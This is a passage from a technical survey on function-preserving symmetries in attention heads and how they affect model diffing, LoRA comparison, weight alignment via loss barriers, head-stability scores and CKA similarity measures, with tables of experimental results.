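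To measure the effect on a language model, Kim trained a model with 123.8 million parameters for 10,000 steps, then reset the optimizer and made four copies of the model. One was a control. In the other three, Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in both the attention and feed-forward layers, multiplying one matrix of each pair by a factor and dividing the other by the same factor. The factor rose from 1 in the first layer to about 100 in the last. The rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001.

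Kim then trained all four versions for another 5,000 steps, periodically rebalancing two of the rescaled versions. Rebalancing made the norms in each pair equal (hard) or closer (soft) without changing the function. Kim repeated the experiment with seven random seeds. The table gives the final perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better).

| Version | Final perplexity (mean ± standard deviation) |
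|---|---|
| Control | 20.84 ± 0.25 |
| Rescaled | 24.62 ± 0.58 |
| Rescaled, hard rebalancing | 20.85 ± 0.25 |
| Rescaled, soft rebalancing | 20.85 ± 0.25 |

Within each seed, the rescaled version finished 3.78 ± 0.42 worse than the control. Rebalancing removed almost all of this gap, so the damage came from the model's position on the orbit, not from an accidental change to its function.

The rescaling was extreme compared with what training usually produces. In Pythia 410M, a released language model, the query and key norms start almost equal and drift apart by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers during training. In the larger Pythia 1B, they stay within about 4% of each other. When Kim trained a 101-million-parameter model without artificial rescaling, rebalancing changed the final perplexity by only 0.025 ± 0.034, consistent with Morrow's finding that rebalancing made no visible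 difference.

The closest evidence on fine-tuning is Kim's test on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Kim fine-tuned three versions that initially computed the same function: the released weights, a version with balanced query and key norms, and a version with W_Q divided by 8 and W_K multiplied by 8. After 200 AdamW steps on the same data, the rescaled version's top prediction differed from the balanced version's at 7.3% of 16,384 held-out positions, while the released version's differed at 0.65%. Kim ran each version only once, but the results suggest that ordinary imbalance has a small effect on what a short fine-tuning run learns, while a deliberate rescaling can have a noticeable one.

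### Reading a change in the weights

Model diffing means finding what changed inside a model between two versions of it. Suppose fine-tuning changes W_Q by ΔW_Q and W_K by ΔW_K. The QK product then changes by

ΔP = ΔW_Q^T W_K + W_Q^T ΔW_K + ΔW_Q^T ΔW_K

The first two terms can cancel. For any d_h × d_h matrix S, let

ΔW_Q = −S^T W_Q and ΔW_K = S W_K

The first term is then −W_Q^T S W_K and the second is its negative, which leaves only

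ΔP = −W_Q^T S² W_K

Morrow reaches the same conclusion in a different way and gives the second-order remainder, which is much smaller than the changes to the matrices if S is small. With RoPE, the first-order terms cancel at every distance only if S does no more than rotate and scale within coordinate pairs.

Ranking heads by how much their stored matrices changed can give the opposite order from ranking them by how much their attention scores changed. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks W_Q by 10% and enlarges W_K by 10% in head A, and enlarges both by 3% in head B. The product of the two matrices becomes 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the original in head A, a change of 1%, and 1.03² = 1.061 times the original in head B, a change of 6%. The changes to the stored matrices are more than three times larger in head A, but the change to the attention scores is about six times larger in head B.

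Cosine similarity has the same problem. Turning the queries and keys together by 20 degrees within every coordinate pair lowers it to 0.94 for both matrices without changing the head's attention. Turning only the keys, by 10 degrees, changes the attention scores, yet the similarity stays at 1 for the query matrix and falls only to 0.98 for the key matrix.

Changes also look larger or smaller depending on how the parent stores its weights. If both versions of a head have W_Q multiplied by c and W_K divided by c, the combined squared norm of the changes becomes

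c² ‖ΔW_Q‖_F² + ‖ΔW_K‖_F² / c²

The measured weight change can be as large as we like, even though the fine-tuning is the same. Researchers also use gradients to decide which heads matter most. Kim (2026) proved in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that we can put the heads in any order of gradient norm, without changing the function, by choosing a suitable scaling factor c for each head. The same argument works for norms of weight changes, as long as both matrices of every pair have changed.

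In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, rescaling left a median of one of the top three heads in place. In a separate set of 324 tests on one classifier, the top three heads before and after rescaling overlapped by 79% on average when the rescaling was mild and by 51% when it was aggressive. The eight released models in the study were close to balanced, needing factors of 0.84 to 1.08 to equalize the norms in each pair, so ordinary imbalance probably distorts rankings less than the rescaling in these tests did. Dividing each change by the norm of the original matrix removes the dependence on c, but it does not detect changes that cancel between W_Q and W_K.

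A fine-tuned model may also stop sharing its parent's basis. Kim's gradient study notes that several compression methods rescale or rotate weights without changing the function. If someone applied one of these methods to the fine-tuned model but not to its parent, a raw weight comparison would show changes from both compression and training.

Even when only training changes the weights between versions, the result of comparing them can depend on the starting weights. In Kim's test of the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 with Lion, a layer-by-layer rescaling preserved the model's function but increased the first update to the deepest key matrix from 0.01% of the matrix's size to about 1%. After 400 steps, the matrix's cosine similarity to its starting version was only 0.46. This drop partly reflects real change, since the models no longer computed the same function by then, but the similarity alone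 is not enough to determine how much.

Comparing a head's raw weights with its parent's is therefore more reliable for showing that the head has changed little than for showing that it has changed a lot. If all four matrices have barely moved, the QK and OV products have barely moved either, at least relative to the sizes of the matrices that form them. If the matrices have moved a lot, the head's function may or may not have changed. A small change can still matter, as in the fine-tuned CLIP models.

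The remedy is to compute ΔP, along with the corresponding change in the OV product. Neither depends on the basis inside the head, and neither requires a large calculation. We can group the three terms as

ΔP = ΔW_Q^T (W_K + ΔW_K) + W_Q^T ΔW_K

which has rank at most 2d_h, or 128 in GPT-2 small. For a model with RoPE, inserting Θ_n between the query and key factors gives the change at relative distance n. Converting both versions to a canonical form first is less reliable, because a small change can reorder singular values that are nearly equal.

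The ambiguity disappears if fine-tuning updates W_Q but keeps a full-rank W_K frozen. The weights then cannot move along the query-key orbit, and ΔP is just ΔW_Q^T W_K. Any change to W_Q therefore changes the product, although the norm of ΔW_Q still does not determine by how much.

### LoRA factors

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that keeps a weight matrix W frozen and learns an update to it as a product of two thin matrices:

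W → W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is small, often 8 or 16. The update BA has the same kind of redundancy as a head. For any invertible r × r matrix F, replacing B by BF and A by F^{-1}A leaves BA unchanged, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains. With r = 8, that gives 64 free dimensions for every matrix LoRA adapts. Two adapters can therefore make identical changes to a model while their A matrices look unrelated.

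Multiplying the factors removes this ambiguity. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that the projections onto the column space of B and the row space of A are the same for every choice of F, so these subspaces are also safe to compare. If two adapters share a frozen, full-rank A, their B matrices can be compared directly too, because any F other than the identity would change A.

Merging adapters shows what can go wrong when people work with the factors. Adding the factors of two adapters gives

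(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1

The last two terms depend on how each adapter stores its update. If two adapters are identical, flipping the signs of both factors in one of them leaves its update unchanged. But the summed factors are then zero, so the merged adapter does nothing, whereas adding the updates themselves would give twice the original. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) classifies merging methods by whether they have this problem. Adding the full updates avoids it, but several widely used methods that combine the factors separately do not.

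The individual columns of B and rows of A are no more meaningful than the coordinates inside a head. Kim's gradient study changed the basis in six trained adapters for text classifiers. The classifiers' predictions stayed the same, but different components could score as expendable. Kim also proved that, depending on the basis, deleting one component can change the update by any amount from the update's smallest nonzero singular value upwards.

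*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) tries to make the components meaningful by training with a method that favours a particular basis. In two adapters, the method's ranking of components captured the update with fewer components than random orderings of the same components, and came close to the best possible ranking, given by the singular value decomposition. This is good evidence for the ordering but weaker evidence for the basis, because the random orderings all used the basis that training had produced. Comparing that basis with randomly rotated ones would test it more directly.

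If LoRA adapts both W_Q and W_K, the updates ΔW_Q and ΔW_K can still offset each other in the QK product. To compare what two adapters do to a head's attention, we therefore have to multiply out BA for each matrix and then compute ΔP.

### Studies that interpret fine-tuning from weights

Published studies differ in how much they depend on the basis. Gentile and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP barely moved the directions in which heads write. They used OV products throughout, so their measurements are the same for all equivalent versions of a head's weights. Full fine-tuning and LoRA gave similar results, so the finding does not seem specific to one training method.

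They also tested whether the singular vectors of the original model's OV products have the meanings assigned to them. Using bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, they removed the directions their method linked to backgrounds. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen directions lowered it slightly, to 45.1%. This supports the labels on the original directions, but it does not directly test the labels on the changes made by fine-tuning. The study leaves out QK products, so its conclusion that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features applies to what heads write and not to where they attend.

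*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares the singular values of individual weight matrices before and after post-training, the further training that, for example, turns a base model into an assistant. The main singular values of a matrix all changed by nearly the same factor, and that factor was similar across layers and types of matrix.

Rotations inside a head do not affect singular values, but scalings and shears do, so these measurements partly depend on the basis. A change of basis does not easily explain a shared scaling factor, though, because rescaling that preserves a head's function enlarges one matrix of a pair and shrinks the other. Multiplying both W_Q and W_K by α multiplies the QK product by α², so a shared factor suggests a real change in the strength of attention. But nearly proportional singular values do not show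 that a head kept its function, since reversing the sign of W_K would leave them unchanged.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used weight differences, without access to the training data, to find behaviours that fine-tuning had added. They took the top singular vectors of the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base, then monitored how closely the model's activations aligned with those directions as it processed text. In released OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, they found signs of training on mathematical problems, emoji use and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

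For attention matrices, the choice of directions depends partly on the basis. If both versions of a head undergo the same change of basis N, the difference between their output matrices becomes ΔW_O N^{-1}. Its columns still span the same subspace of the residual stream, but the top singular vectors within that subspace can change. A different parent model that computes the same function could therefore produce a different list of directions. The findings about behaviour depend less on the basis than the list does, because they are also checked against activations.

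In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in words, without inspecting the matrices. They trained the adapter on a collection of fine-tuned models with known changes. In two proof-of-concept tests, models with the adapter accurately described hidden behaviours and summarized knowledge acquired in fine-tuning.

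The method still relies on a shared basis, because the adapter adds fixed numbers to particular matrices. Rewriting a fine-tuned model's heads in a new basis would not change how the model behaves on its own, but it would change how the model behaves with the adapter unless we rewrote the adapter to match. Models fine-tuned from the same parent normally share a basis, since the drift AdamW adds in a short run is probably small, but a model that someone has rotated or rescaled after fine-tuning may not.

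## Controlled experiments: aligning separately trained models

A fine-tuned model keeps the head order and coordinates of the model it started from. Two models that start from different random weights share neither, so researchers have to align them before comparing their heads. Researchers can test the alignment by averaging the two models' weights. If the models differ only by symmetry, a perfect alignment makes their weights identical, and the average is the same model. If they also differ slightly in function, the average should still work about as well as either model.

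Without alignment, averaging weights can fail even for two equivalent copies of one head. Suppose a one-dimensional head has W_Q = 1 and W_K = 6, and its copy has W_Q = 6 and W_K = 1. Both averages are 3.5, and their product is 12.25 instead of 6, so the averaged head's scores are about twice as large. If the copy instead has W_Q = −1 and W_K = −6, both averages are zero and the averaged head attends to every token equally.

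### Loss barriers and weight matching

The *loss barrier* measures how badly averaging fails. If θ_A and θ_B are the full sets of weights of two models and L is the loss, the barrier is

max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

where λ runs from 0 to 1. Some papers subtract (1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B) instead, which makes no difference if the two models have the same loss. For a language model, a barrier of 0.4 means that perplexity rises by about half along the path, and a barrier of 4.35 means that it rises 77-fold. Two models with a barrier near zero are said to show linear mode connectivity.

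*Weight matching* searches for the permutations and changes of basis that bring one network's weights closest to the other's. It needs no data. The transformed network computes the same function as before, but the path between the two networks' weights changes.

The method comes from work on older kinds of network, in which the main symmetry is the order of the neurons. According to *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026), Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that separately trained networks would be linearly connected once their neurons were in the same order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this, but only for networks with layer normalization that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Later work extended the result to other kinds of normalization. In *BUMP*'s own experiments on image classifiers of normal or double width, the barriers between networks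 stayed large after their neurons were matched.

Kiss and colleagues also found a sign that matching recovers a real correspondence between networks. In classifiers 16 times the normal width, moving the weights a tenth of the way towards those of an aligned partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving towards the same partner without alignment lowered it by 0.07 points, and moving in a random direction had almost no effect.

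Weight matching mainly aligns the singular vectors with the largest singular values, according to *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024). This can be enough for a low loss barrier between the models, because the inputs to hidden layers tend to point along those directions. Stronger weight decay leaves fewer large singular values, so fewer singular vectors need to be aligned and a low barrier is easier to reach.

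### The two-stage algorithm for attention heads

Tran and colleagues used their classification of symmetries to develop a method for matching attention layers. The method first pairs the heads, then aligns the coordinates within each pair.

To pair the heads, they compute a cost for matching head i of model A with head j of model B. Writing P for a QK product and Z for an OV product, the cost is

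C_ij = ‖P̄_i^A − P̄_j^B‖_F² + ‖Z_i^A − Z_j^B‖_F²

where P̄ is P with the mean of each row subtracted. Subtracting the row means is meant to remove a component that softmax cancels. This is exact only if the entries of every token's vector have the same sum, as they do under layer normalization with folded gains. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost, in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of heads.

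The two terms of the cost have no natural common scale, because rescaling the whole residual stream changes the OV products but not the QK products. The balance between matching heads by how they attend and matching them by what they write therefore depends partly on how the models store their weights.

For each matched pair, the second stage looks for the invertible matrix M that minimizes

‖W_Q^A − M^{-T} W_Q^B‖_F² + ‖W_K^A − M W_K^B‖_F²

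It starts with the best rotation or reflection, which has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of

W_Q^A (W_Q^B)^T + W_K^A (W_K^B)^T

is XΣY^T, the best choice is M = XY^T. Gradient descent then improves M without requiring it to be a rotation. The same procedure aligns W_V and W_O with a second matrix, N.

With RoPE, M may only rotate and scale within coordinate pairs, so the search splits into d_h/2 separate problems. We can write the two rows of W_Q that belong to a pair as one complex vector q, and the two rows of W_K as k. M multiplies k_B by re^{iα} and q_B by e^{iα}/r, where r is the scaling factor and α the angle. For a given r, the best angle has a formula, which leaves a function of r alone to minimize:

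‖q_B‖²/r² + r²‖k_B‖² − 2|a/r + rb|

Here a is the complex inner product of q_A and q_B, and b is that of k_A and k_B. A head with d_h = 128 needs 64 such one-variable searches.

### Results for a single layer

Tran and colleagues tested the parts of the method on six-layer image and text classifiers with four heads per layer. They reset a trained model's first attention layer to random weights and retrained only that layer, repeating this with different random seeds. They then measured the barriers between the resulting models.

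Four heads have only 24 possible orders, so the team could try them all. The algorithm chose an order whose loss barrier was higher than the best order's by at most 5% of the gap between the barriers for the best order and for no alignment.

The table shows the barrier remaining after alignment as a percentage of the barrier without alignment. The ranges span the averages for four datasets, each with and without RoPE.

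| What the method aligned | Loss barrier left | Accuracy barrier left |
|---|---|---|
| Head order only | 62–91% | 41–96% |
| Head order, and a rotation inside each head | 10–16% | 10–16% |
| Head order, and the full change of basis | 7–11% | 7–11% |

Matching the heads correctly therefore helped little while their internal coordinates still differed. Rotations removed most of the barrier, and more general changes of basis removed only a few percentage points more. This fits the finding that W_Q and W_K usually stay close to balanced during training, because two exactly balanced versions of the same head differ only by a rotation.

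These models were an easy case because all the other layers were frozen. Every retrained layer had to read and write the same residual coordinates, so the team could compare QK and OV products directly. The results show that most of the barrier between two versions of one attention layer came from how the layers stored their computation, but not that the same holds for whole models.

Tran and colleagues also retrained larger parts of the network. Except in one ImageNet setting, barriers stayed low when they retrained either all the attention layers or the first attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it. When they retrained all the attention and feed-forward layers, they found low-barrier paths only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet and three large text datasets, even after trying many head orders and random seeds. They suggest that larger datasets and models make the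 loss landscape too complex for linear connections.

### Aligning the residual stream as well

Fully retrained models may use different residual coordinates, and the two-stage algorithm does not rotate the residual stream to align them. Theus and colleagues add this step by collecting the weights that read from and write to the stream in each model and finding the rotation or reflection that brings the two collections closest. They then match feed-forward neurons and heads in the rotated coordinates, measuring the mismatch between heads almost as Tran and colleagues do, and repeat the process until it converges.

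They then refine the result with *learned matching*, which adjusts the permutations and the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the loss of models near the middle of the path. The endpoints still compute their original functions. Unlike weight matching, learned matching requires training data.

The table shows the barriers for small image classifiers (vision transformers, or ViTs) and a GPT-2-style language model. All of them have six layers, and Theus and colleagues trained them from scratch.

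| Alignment | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching by activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual coordinates only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

With learned matching, rotating the residual stream's coordinates instead of reordering them reduced the barrier in the language model from 1.58 to 0.41.

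Learned matching left the pairing of heads and neurons essentially unchanged and mainly adjusted the residual rotation, usually by less than 45 degrees in any direction. Theus and colleagues conclude that weight matching already finds good permutations and that its weak point is the rotation. This gives some support to pairing heads from weights alone. However, the learned search started from the weight-matched permutations, and gradient descent is poor at moving between permutations, so it might have kept the pairing even if it was wrong.

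Theus and colleagues do not align the coordinates inside each head, arguing that its QK and OV products already describe it completely. The products are enough for pairing heads, but, as Tran and colleagues object, averaging the stored matrices also requires aligned coordinates. Averaging the products instead would avoid this problem, but the average of two QK products can have rank 2d_h, and a head of the original size allows a rank of at most d_h.

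### Models with billions of parameters

Li and Shen combined both kinds of alignment and applied them to released models. They rotated and rescaled the residual stream, permuted heads and neurons, and changed the basis inside each head. In their main method, *dual learned matching*, gradient descent adjusts both models at once but keeps the permutations that weight matching found.

Most of their language models come from Pythia, a series that EleutherAI released in several sizes. Each size has one version trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and one trained on the Pile with duplicates removed. The table shows barriers on WikiText, a dataset of Wikipedia text.

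| Alignment | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching as in Theus and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Dual learned matching | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Dual learned matching also reduced the barrier from 3.74 to 0.18 for Pythia-6.9B and from 8.10 to 1.53 for a pair of 7-billion-parameter OLMo models. Without the changes of basis inside heads, the barrier rose from 0.18 to 0.37 for Pythia-160M and from 0.82 to 1.48 for a medium-sized image model. In Pythia, the OV changes of basis accounted for the whole effect. One likely reason is that Pythia uses RoPE, which restricts changes of basis in W_Q and W_K but not in W_V and W_O.

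The low barriers overstate how well the models fit together. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, but the alignment was trained on about 410 million tokens of WikiText. For Pythia-1B, the alignment had more than 10 million adjustable parameters, counting only the residual rotation and the OV changes of basis. Adjusting them can't change what the two endpoint models compute, but it can adapt the models between them to WikiText.

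The perplexities along the path suggest that this happened. Both Pythia-1B endpoints have a perplexity of about 17.7. Perplexity falls to 13.0 a tenth of the way along the path and rises to 22.3 at the midpoint. The barrier is therefore 0.23 when measured from the endpoints and 0.54 when measured from the lowest point on the path. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the corresponding barriers are 0.18 and 0.48. The image models, which had already trained on the data used for alignment, barely improved near their endpoints.

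Averaging also lowered accuracy on other tasks. On SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions, Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 64.4% after matching and averaging. On PIQA, which has two choices per question, it fell from 71.0% to 56.4%. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities, and suggest that a longer alignment might preserve more of them.

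### Why the three studies disagree

| Study | What differed between the models | Residual stream | What guided the alignment | Lowest barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | From one attention layer to all attention and feed-forward layers | Not rotated | Weights | 7–11% of the original for one layer; no low-barrier path after full retraining on large datasets |
| Theus and colleagues | Whole small models, trained with different seeds | Rotated | Weights, then loss | 0 for image models, 0.41 for a language model |
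| Li and Shen | Whole released models, usually with different training data | Rotated and rescaled | Weights, then loss | 0.06–0.86 for Pythia, 1.53 for OLMo |

The failure that Tran and colleagues report for full retraining may come from their method, which neither rotates the residual stream nor uses the loss to guide the search. Both steps greatly reduced barriers in the other two studies. Li and Shen's results for much larger models are also evidence against the suggestion that scale itself rules out low-barrier paths, although part of the performance of the models on those paths comes from training on WikiText.

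The most puzzling disagreement is over weight matching alone, which removed about two-thirds of the barrier between Theus and colleagues' language models but almost none of the barrier between Pythia models. Theus and colleagues' models were small and shallow and differed only in their random seeds. The Pythia models had more layers, so errors in a single residual rotation can accumulate, and their training data differed slightly. No experiment has separated these possible explanations. Until one does, success in matching small models is weak evidence that weights alone can pair the heads of large ones.

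Li and Shen also used existing models, so they did not control the random seeds. If the two versions of a Pythia model started from the same weights, aligning them would be easier than aligning independent models.

### What a barrier can and cannot prove

The barrier that remains after alignment is an upper limit on the barrier under the best possible alignment, which could be much lower. Tran and colleagues point out that there is generally no way to certify that a matching is the best available, even with a complete list of symmetries. A high barrier therefore cannot prove that two models compute different functions.

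Li and Shen's own results show how much the search matters. They proved that transforming only one model can achieve any alignment that transforming both can. Yet transforming both lowered the barrier from 0.28 to 0.23 for Pythia-1B and from 1.05 to 0.82 for the medium-sized image model, so the one-sided search had missed better paths.

Correcting for every exact symmetry would still not be enough to align separately trained models. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) studies changes to the weights that preserve a layer's output only on the inputs it actually receives. For example, if some neurons receive no input from a particular pixel of an image, swapping them with other neurons is not an exact symmetry. But if neighbouring pixels contain nearly the same information, any of the neurons can still learn any of the features, so two training runs may assign the features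 differently.

RoPE creates a similar situation in attention heads, because its slowest coordinate pairs are nearly interchangeable over short distances. Two heads could store the same information in different slow pairs and behave alike on short texts. Tran and colleagues' second stage would leave these heads misaligned, because it only rotates and scales within each pair.

A low barrier is more informative, but how much it shows depends on how the alignment was found. If weight matching alone produces it, the two sets of weights must already have had much in common. If the alignment was trained by gradient descent on the loss, that training may account for part of the low barrier. Theus and colleagues also try "soft" permutations, which mix several heads or neurons together. These can lower the loss in the middle of the path, but the transformed endpoint generally no longer computes exactly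 the original function, so the result no longer tests symmetry.

A low barrier, even one of zero, is evidence that two models are broadly compatible, but a claim about a particular pair of heads needs evidence about that pair. The barrier is measured on the loss of the whole model, and if a head contributes little, pairing it with an unrelated head barely raises that loss.

### Comparing heads by where they attend

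Researchers can avoid the alignment problem by comparing what heads do on the same text. An attention pattern is a table of weights between token positions, so it does not depend on any basis, and patterns from different models can be compared directly.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test whether training the same architecture again produces the same heads. They studied 26 configurations of GPT-like models, which varied in depth, number of heads, optimizer and whether they had feed-forward layers. They trained 50 models with different seeds for each configuration with two, four or eight layers, and five for each of the two configurations of GPT-2 small.

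Their stability score for a head works as follows:

1. Run 100 prompts through two models and flatten each head's attention pattern on each prompt into a vector.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the head's pattern and that of every head in the same layer of the other model, and average over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the best match.
4. Repeat this for every other model with the same configuration, and average the results.

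In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, the mean stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In the models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Heads in the middle layers also differed most from the other heads in their own layer.

These two findings are probably connected. If all the heads in a layer attend in nearly the same way, each will have a good match in another model. A score near 1 can therefore mean that training reliably produces a particular specialized head, or only that the layer's heads are all alike. The score also ignores the OV product, so heads that match well may write different outputs to the residual stream.

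Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly. Most heads still matched best with heads at the same depth, but matches for middle-layer heads were spread more widely across neighbouring layers. This could contribute to loss barriers, because all three alignment methods pair heads only within a layer, and moving a head to another layer generally changes the model's function.

### Weight decay and the size of the attention scores

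Bali and colleagues found that models trained with AdamW, which includes weight decay, had more stable heads than models trained with Adam. The improvement was clear in models with 8 or 12 layers and in all models without feed-forward layers, but small in shallow models with feed-forward layers. Perplexity stayed nearly the same.

They also found that layers whose query matrices had larger norms tended to be less stable. The correlation was −0.84 in the eight-layer, eight-head model trained with Adam, and −0.51 and −0.82 in the two versions of GPT-2 small. Their near-perfect correlations for two-layer models are uninformative because any two points lie on a line. They suggest that growing weights make heads unstable and that weight decay limits the growth. The norm of the QK product would be a better measure of this growth than the norm of W_Q, which can change without changing what the head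 does.

Weight decay could also raise the stability score by making attention more diffuse, even if the heads agree no better on how to rank the tokens. Suppose one head gives two tokens scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Their attention weights are about 73% and 27% in opposite orders, and the cosine similarity is 0.65. If all the scores are ten times larger, each head still ranks the tokens the same way, but it attends almost entirely to its higher-scoring token and the similarity falls to nearly zero. Comparing models whose attention is equally diffuse would test this explanation.

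Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of this drop may be an artefact. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head has the same attention pattern at that position, which makes up a smaller share of a longer prompt. For example, a head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the first token have a similarity of 0.2 on a 5-token prompt and 0.02 on a 50-token prompt.

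Finally, Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured how much perplexity rose. In later layers, less stable heads tended to matter more, but the correlations were small and noisy. If the pattern holds up, the heads that matter most in those layers would be the hardest to find again in another model.

### The bias of CKA on activations

Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream is much more stable across seeds than the heads. Because each model has its own residual basis, they could not measure the residual stream the way they measured the heads, so they used CKA on activations from 100 prompts. The two scores have different scales and different values for unrelated models, so a higher number for the residual stream does not by itself show that it is more stable.

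CKA on activations also has a bias that can make unrelated models look nearly identical. Linear CKA compares two tables of dot products, K = XX^T and L = YY^T, where the n × d matrices X and Y contain the two models' activations on n inputs. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activation vector with itself. When d is much larger than n, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the diagonals dominate and both tables look like multiples of the identity matrix.

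Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured the effect with random numbers. Two unrelated sets of 200 samples in 8,192 dimensions had a CKA of 0.976. A simple approximation explains this value. For unrelated random data, the average of ⟨K, L⟩ is proportional to d²n, and the average of ‖K‖_F² is proportional to dn(d + n), so CKA is about

d / (d + n)

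which gives 8,192/8,392 = 0.976.

The remedy is *debiased CKA*. It sets the diagonals of the tables to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and replaces each inner product in the CKA formula by

[tr(K̃L̃) + (1^T K̃ 1)(1^T L̃ 1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 (1^T K̃L̃ 1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The second and third terms apply the centring without reintroducing the diagonals. For the same random data, the score fell from 0.976 to 0.001.

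Other studies support the correction. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity between random matrices with 1,024 samples and up to 250,000 features. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calibrated ordinary CKA against shuffled data and obtained nearly the same values as debiased CKA. But *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that debiased CKA can give very low scores to perfectly aligned representations if researchers record only some of the neurons. This matters mainly for brain recordings, since researchers can read every coordinate of a language model's residual stream.

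Bali and colleagues used standard CKA with a kernel that depends on the distance between activations. This version compares every input with itself, which biases scores upward. If each prompt contributes one sample, linear CKA would score random data in 512 dimensions, the width of most of their models, at about 512/612, or 0.84. Real activations are concentrated in fewer directions, which reduces the bias, but only debiased scores would show by how much.

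Models that have little in common can still score high after debiasing. Tang and colleagues compared seven released language models, none derived from another, on 200 questions. The debiased scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. When the team replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average was still 0.46. A study of stability across seeds therefore needs scores from untrained models of the same architecture as a baseline.

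## Observation within one model: do weight measures find heads with known jobs?

The heads of one model share a residual stream, so researchers can compare them without aligning anything first. In GPT-2 small, they can also check the result against earlier work, which has identified the jobs of dozens of heads. If similar weights mean similar functions, a good similarity measure should pick out heads with the same job.

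### Doing the same job and feeding one another

*Induction heads* continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is A, an induction head raises the probability of B. It depends on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer, which attends from each token to the one before it:

1. At B, the previous-token head writes to the residual stream that the preceding token was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches the key at B because of this information.
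3. The induction head attends to B and copies it.

To find heads with the same job, such as two induction heads, we compare matrices of the same type, for example keys with keys. Heads with different jobs can also be connected, as when a previous-token head feeds an induction head. To find these pairs, we compare the earlier head's output matrix with the later head's query, key or value matrix.

Yamagiwa and colleagues first looked for heads that feed into other heads in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. The projection kernel between outputs and keys was large for only two pairs of heads, which connected the two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs and gave more weight to unrelated pairs.

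### The labelled heads of GPT-2 small

Most of the labels for GPT-2 small come from a 2023 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues. They studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They replaced the outputs of heads with outputs from altered sentences and measured how the model's answer changed. *Name-mover heads* attend to "Mary" and copy it, while *S-inhibition heads* steer the name movers away from the repeated name, "John". Other classes of heads detect repeated tokens, work against the name movers, or take over when researchers disable the name movers.

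Yamagiwa and colleagues labeled 36 of the 144 heads, using seven classes. Twenty-four of the labels match those in the 2023 study. They assigned the other 12 from attention patterns on repeated sequences of random tokens, without intervening on the heads. Some of these labels are weak. For example, one previous-token head scored only 0.33 out of 1 for attention to the preceding token.

The benchmark also gives each head only one label, so it treats a name mover and an induction head as doing different jobs. But two name movers had higher induction scores (0.46 and 0.44) than one of the labelled induction heads (0.43).

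### Do the strongest links involve labelled heads?

Yamagiwa and colleagues scored all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, ranked them by score, and checked whether the heads near the top had labels. Moving down the ranking, *precision* is the share of heads found so far that have labels, and *recall* is the share of labelled heads found so far. The ranking is summarized by the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. For a random ranking, it is about the share of heads with labels, which is 0.25 in GPT-2 small.

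They repeated the test on BLOOM-560M, with 44 of 384 heads labelled, and on Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, with 41 of 336.

| Measure | GPT-2, output to query | GPT-2, output to key | GPT-2, output to value | GPT-2 average | BLOOM average | Qwen2 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
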